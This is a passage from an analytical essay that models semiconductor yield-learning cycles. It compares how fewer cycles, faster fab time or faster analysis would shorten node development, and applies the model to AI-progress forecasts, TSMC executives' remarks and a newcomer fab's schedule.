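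Simulators are less reliable for new materials for a related reason. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted their simulator until it roughly reproduced existing experiments. With a new material, engineers have few experiments to match, so they may have to use parameters from an older material, which may cause errors that nobody notices until wafers come back. A simulator also can't predict a fault whose cause is missing from its equations, such as an unexpected reaction between a new film and a later cleaning step.

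Data also go out of date when the process changes. Penkov and colleagues' machine was depositing carbon about 30 percent faster than the laboratory's records indicated, even though the materials were the same. A node in development changes much more, because engineers keep altering it, often before the previous recipe's final yield data arrive. Engineers can partly correct for this by retraining models often and including in the input which steps have changed, but the newest version of the process will always have the least data.

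None of these studies followed a leading-edge node through full-flow cycles, so they can't show that AI reduced the number of cycles. The companies' statements don't show it either. Such a reduction would be hard to measure even with a chipmaker's cooperation, because a company develops each node only once, usually with new machines and a different transistor or layout, and has no identical project without AI to compare it with. If AI cut the count from ten cycles to eight, outsiders probably couldn't tell whether AI, an easier node or a better-managed team was responsible.

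## Would fewer cycles or faster cycles save more time?

Halving the number of learning cycles would save about as much time as cutting a wafer's stay in the fab from 120 days to 50. A simple model shows why:

Total time = serial cycles × (fab time + analysis time)

Analysis time covers everything between the last processing step and the start of the next lot, including testing, diagnosis and deciding what to change. Eight cycles is the low end of the range for a current node. If each cycle takes 120 days in the fab and 14 days of analysis, eight take 1,072 days, or almost three years.

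| Case | Cycles | Fab days | Analysis days | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 120 | 14 | 1,072 |
| Half the cycles | 4 | 120 | 14 | 536 |
| Faster fab | 8 | 50 | 14 | 512 |
| Both | 4 | 50 | 14 | 256 |
| One-day analysis | 8 | 120 | 1 | 968 |
| Very fast fab | 8 | 15 | 14 | 232 |
| Very fast fab and one-day analysis | 8 | 15 | 1 | 128 |

Making both changes cuts the total to about a quarter, but each saves fewer days once the other is in place. Halving the number of cycles saves 536 days in a slow fab and 256 in the faster one.

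Cutting analysis from 14 days to one saves 104 days in all, however fast the fab is. That is 10 percent of the total time when wafers spend 120 days in the fab, and 45 percent when they spend 15.

Cutting the number of cycles by a given percentage always saves more time than cutting fab time by the same percentage, because it removes analysis time as well as fab time. Halving the cycles would leave 536 days, while halving the fab time would leave 592. The 50-day fab saves slightly more than halving the cycles only because it cuts fab time by 58 percent.

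The 14 days of analysis may be far too few. The old ITRS target allowed about one fab cycle time for tracing a new fault, which would now be 120 days. Eight learning cycles would then take 1,920 days. Cutting fab time from 120 days to 50 would save 560 days, while cutting analysis to 14 days would save 848. Whether AI should be used for diagnosis or for moving wafers therefore depends heavily on how long diagnosis takes today, which chipmakers don't publish.

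### The case for speed

Chiang described the advantage of TSMC's three-shift development line to the other Sematech board members: "even if you are twice smarter than me, I still beat you up" (Computer History Museum).

To test this with the model, suppose "twice smarter" means needing half as many cycles, so the rival needs three and TSMC six. If each of the rival's cycles takes three times as long, the rival needs nine units of time to TSMC's six, and TSMC finishes first, as Chiang claimed. But he admitted that threefold was an exaggeration, and the development times he gave suggest 1.3 to 2 times. The two companies would tie if the rival's cycles took twice as long, and the rival would finish well ahead if they took 1.3 times as long.

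Time outside the fab may explain some of the gap between his threefold figure and those development times. If a rival's 120-day cycle consisted of 68 days in the fab and 52 elsewhere, moving wafers through the fab three times as fast would shorten the cycle only to about 75 days. Six such cycles would take about 15 months, which is within the range Chiang gave for TSMC.

AI can't repeat the gain from night shifts where a fab already runs around the clock. Such a fab can still lose time waiting for repairs. Chiang said that when a machine failed at two in the morning, TSMC called in an engineer immediately, whereas an American fab would wait until the next day. A seven-hour wait for a repair delays every lot that needs the machine, and software can't replace a broken part.

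Chip-industry analyst Dan Hutcheson makes a different argument for speed in *Faster learning cycles*. He divides a cycle into the time it takes to ask a question, get an answer and make a decision. Long waits also make people lose their place, so they need time to catch up when the answer arrives. He thinks fast cycles matter far more than money, especially when rival teams are equally talented.

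Hutcheson gives the example of several chipmakers that centralised or outsourced their analysis laboratories to save money, just as the industry was adopting many new materials. The time needed to get an answer rose from a day or less to one or two weeks. He estimates that the chipmakers put billions of dollars of development at risk to save less than $100 million.

With each question, a company that waits two weeks for an answer falls 13 days further behind one that waits a day. Hutcheson calculates that it is a quarter behind after the faster company has worked for a week, and a full node behind after two months. He calls the gains exponential, but they are linear in this calculation, with 91 days lost over seven questions and 780 over 60. The calculation also requires a new question every day, which is possible when engineers are examining chips they already have. When each question needs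 a new full-flow lot, the slower company loses 104 days over eight cycles, the same as in the table.

The loss is larger if one diagnosis requires answering several questions in a row. Engineers may need to find where a chip failed, then what the defect is made of, then which machine left it there. If each cycle involves five such questions, the answers take 70 days at two weeks each, or five days at one day each. Over eight cycles the difference is 520 days, nearly as much as halving the number of cycles would save in the starting case.

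Hutcheson writes that the slow companies fell behind after the 130-nanometre node and that most had given up by the 65-nanometre node. He names none of them and admits that his arithmetic simplifies what happened. He also rejects the usual explanation, that equipment cost too much, but Chiang's account supports it. Chiang said that a small fab pays 15 to 20 percent more for the same machines and leaves many of them idle. Slowness and equipment costs probably both contributed, and a company short of money would be more likely to cut its laboratories.

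Another advantage of faster cycles is that engineers on the 50-day line could learn only half as much from each cycle, perhaps because its lots are smaller, and still finish at about the same time as in the starting case. Sixteen cycles on that line take 1,024 days, slightly less than eight cycles in the starting case.

### The case for learning more from each cycle

Fab time has a physical minimum, and a fab that already uses hot lots for its most urgent experiments may be close to it. Priority slots are also scarce. If a fab can get them for only four of its eight cycles, and each of those four then takes 50 days in the fab, the total is 792 days, compared with 512 if all eight cycles had priority.

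AI can add analysis much more easily than it can add machines. Once an AI developer has the computers, it can use thousands of copies of a model to analyze test data. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung fab engineer, puts the lead time for ASML's EUV machines at 12 to 18 months. Assembling one and setting it up in the fab takes about seven to nine months.

The engineer, who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, says that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, it would greatly speed up defect analysis, but fabs would still have to run wafers for months to see whether the fixes worked. He adds that sensors may not record the signal an AI would need to find a defect.

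The model supports him if AI only speeds up the same analysis. A tenfold speed-up shortens each analysis from 14 days to 1.4, which saves 101 days over eight cycles, or 9 percent of the total. But analysts could instead use the extra time to examine more failed chips, test more explanations against the sensor records, and plan better splits for the next lot. If this lets the fab fix more faults per cycle, it will need fewer cycles. Each cycle avoided saves 134 days, which is more than the fab would save by cutting all eight analyses to one day each.

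Halving the number of cycles would still require each cycle to remove a much larger share of the remaining defects. In the estimate for N2, eight cycles each removed 31 percent. Four cycles would each have to remove 53 percent, which is more than the 2003 ITRS targets implied.

Starting with fewer defects would help less. Suppose AI simulations halved the defects on the first wafers, but engineers still removed 31 percent per cycle. That would save about two cycles, or 268 days.

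### Cycles that analysis can't remove

Engineers can't find some faults until they have fixed others, and some fixes create new faults. Suppose three of the eight cycles are unavoidable for these reasons. An AI that eliminated half of the other five would leave 5.5 cycles on average, or 737 days. An AI that eliminated all five would still leave three cycles, or 402 days.

A faster fab shortens every cycle, including those three, which would take 192 days on the 50-day line. Speed therefore becomes more valuable if AI gets extremely good at diagnosis, because once AI has removed every cycle it can, only shortening the remaining cycles saves more time.

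Neither fewer nor faster cycles would avoid faults that appear only in volume, like the one in TSMC's spin-on insulator. A development line that runs only a few lots would miss such a fault however fast it is, and so would an AI that had only those lots to study. To find the fault, the fab has to make many wafers, which takes time and may require machines it hasn't yet installed.

AI might also shorten the time wafers spend in the fab, not only the analysis. Most of the 120 days is waiting, which better scheduling can reduce without changing how the wafers are processed. If processing takes 30 days and AI cuts the other 90 by a third, fab time falls to 90 days. The total becomes 832 days, a saving of 240. That is more than twice the saving from cutting analysis to one day, and it needs no new machines.

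This is an illustration, because no one has published such a result for a leading-edge development line. Fabs have used scheduling software for decades, so AI would have to improve on what they already have. AI would also help least in an empty fab, where there are few queues to shorten.

Speed and yield can improve together. Tan and Zinsner reported in April 2026 that better cycle times and yields, especially on the Intel 3 process, had helped the profits of Intel's data-centre business. They didn't credit AI. Intel 3 was an older process than 18A, so its engineers had to change the recipe less often.

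### What forecasts of AI progress assume

Writers on AI takeoff, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own progress and other technology, disagree about how much physical experiments would slow it. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by JS Denain and Anson Ho, quotes her as an example of a common type of claim. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Denain and Ho argue that such claims often rest only on AI becoming more capable, with little analysis of how hard the technology is to build. They propose working through possible designs in engineering detail and stating the assumed AI abilities openly.

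For a chip process, such an analysis could start by counting the cycles that fit into the forecast period. At 134 days each, a fab completes about five in two years, so bringing up even one node in that time would require cutting the number of cycles from eight to five. At 64 days each, 11 cycles fit. Cotra's forecast is not about conventional fabs, and superhuman AI might invent a faster way to make chips, but it would still have to develop that method through experiments that take time.

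Some people in these debates also assume that a superintelligent AI would learn ten times as much from each experiment as people do. Applying this directly to the model would reduce eight cycles to one, or 134 days. But "ten times as much" could mean ten times as much information per wafer, and information about visible faults doesn't reveal the hidden ones. If three cycles are unavoidable, the same AI would need 402 days. So even if a forecast has the right number for learning per experiment, using only that number can make it wrong by a factor of three.

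Economists similarly distinguish between inputs that can replace each other and inputs that can't. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies this distinction to thinking and computing power in AI research. In its formula, a parameter determines how well one input can make up for a lack of the other. When that parameter is below zero, the scarce input sets a hard limit on output.

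Chip development fits both descriptions. If AI only speeds up analysis, the eight fab runs still take at least 960 days. If AI makes some of those runs unnecessary, thinking replaces experiments until only the unavoidable cycles are left.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues against the view that AI will change the economy mainly by automating research. On the forum LessWrong, a defender of the article points out that technological progress also depends on the infrastructure, tools and labour that make experiments possible. In a fab, these include spare machines, clean-room space and technicians who can repair a pump at night. An AI limited to office work could reduce the number of cycles, but without these resources it could not shorten each cycle very much.

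*Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (Chen, 2026) predicts that chip development could take a third as long as it does today, and that many advanced chips will take six to nine months. Chen is an architect at Tenstorrent, which designs AI chips, and most of his examples concern design and validation rather than the manufacturing process. If the same reduction applied to a new process, 1,072 days would fall to about 357, or four cycles of 89 days or eight of 45. Chen gives no evidence that either is possible, and he notes that production limits will become visible sooner as design speeds up.

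The Samsung engineer's best-known estimate is that AI would raise the growth of leading-edge chip capacity from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent. He calls this a guess based on experience. The estimate is for output, which depends on how many fabs and machines companies can build, so AI could halve the time needed to bring up a node and still leave the growth of output almost unchanged.

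### What C.C. Wei's five to seven years include

In July 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts that a new technology such as A14 now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts" (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). His figure covers developing the technology, building the capacity and ramping it up. Yield learning is only part of that, so his remark doesn't settle whether AI could speed it up.

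Three months earlier, an analyst had asked Wei about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips. Wei replied that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up (TSMC, 2026). Together, these take up three to five of the five to seven years. The stages must overlap, because the remaining two years or so are too short for all of development. N2 took up to 32 months just to get from a 50 percent SRAM yield to volume production.

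The starting case's 1,072 days would fit easily within Wei's range of five to seven years. If AI and a faster fab cut those days to 256, and nothing else caused a delay, the range would fall to roughly three to five years, which is about as long as Wei allows for building and ramping a fab. His statement is therefore good evidence that a new node takes a long time, but weak evidence about how much of that time AI could save.

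Wei also has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty. In July he repeated "no shortcut" when an analyst asked about competition from Intel and Samsung, and said that changing chipmakers was not like buying milk from another shop. He said a customer would need about five years to learn a technology, try test chips, prepare capacity and ramp up. He had given a similar number for developing the technology itself, so it is probably a rough guide rather than a measured duration.

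### How the result differs for a newcomer

An established company can develop a node in one fab while it builds another for production. A newcomer has to build a fab before it can run its first wafer there. The next table assumes that construction takes 2.5 years (913 days), the middle of Wei's range, and that the established company starts construction and yield learning on the same day. Its total is therefore the longer of the two times, while the newcomer's is their sum. Neither total includes the time to increase output afterwards.

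| Case | Established company, days | Newcomer, days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,072 | 1,985 |
| Half the cycles | 913 | 1,449 |
| Faster fab | 913 | 1,425 |
| Both | 913 | 1,169 |

For the established company, construction time soon becomes the limit, and after that neither fewer nor faster cycles would bring its launch forward. It could start building earlier, but it would then be spending billions on a fab for a process that might not work. For the newcomer, every day saved brings the launch forward by a day, up to 816 days if it makes both changes. Even so, its total time falls by only 41 percent, because AI analysis doesn't speed up construction or machine installation.

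The newcomer would also spend less time per cycle in the fab, because its fab is emptier, and more time on analysis, because its engineers are less experienced. Suppose it needs 12 cycles, each with 60 days in the fab and 30 days of analysis. The total is 1,080 days, nearly the same as in the starting case, but the best way to reduce it is different.

| Change | Total days | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
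| None | 1,080 | 0 |
| Fab time from 60 to 40 days | 840 | 240 |
| Analysis from 30 to 5 days | 780 | 300 |
| Cycles from 12 to 8 | 720 | 360 |

The newcomer has less waiting to remove, so each further day saved in the fab is harder to get. Better analysis would help it most, and would help it more than a company with a crowded fab and expert engineers. But the newcomer also has the least data from which an AI could learn to do that analysis.

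A newcomer could buy some of the missing knowledge. Intel announced in April 2026 that it would partner with Musk's SpaceX, xAI and Tesla to support Terafab. If Terafab starts from one of Intel's processes, it could skip some early cycles. If it can run experiments in Intel's fabs during construction, its schedule would be closer to the established company's. In their remarks, Tan and Zinsner didn't say whether the partnership includes use of Intel's processes or fabs.

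The newcomer also has to choose how many machines to buy. Chiang said that a 16-nanometre process needs about 300 different kinds. The fastest can process 300 wafers an hour and the slowest only three, so a line with one of each makes at most three wafers an hour, or about three lots a day. That is enough for many experiments, and most queues would be short because most of the machines would sit idle. But the slowest machine would be busy all the time, and any breakdown would stop every lot that needed the broken machine. A second copy of the slowest machine would double the line's output, or remove its worst queue if the company started no more wafers than before.

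Such a line would be far too small to make chips cheaply. Chiang estimates that a leading-edge fab must make at least 30,000 wafers a month to be competitive, about 14 times as many as this line could make. An AI developer could fill the idle machines once it had finished most of its learning, but any faults that appear only in volume production would then take longer to fix.
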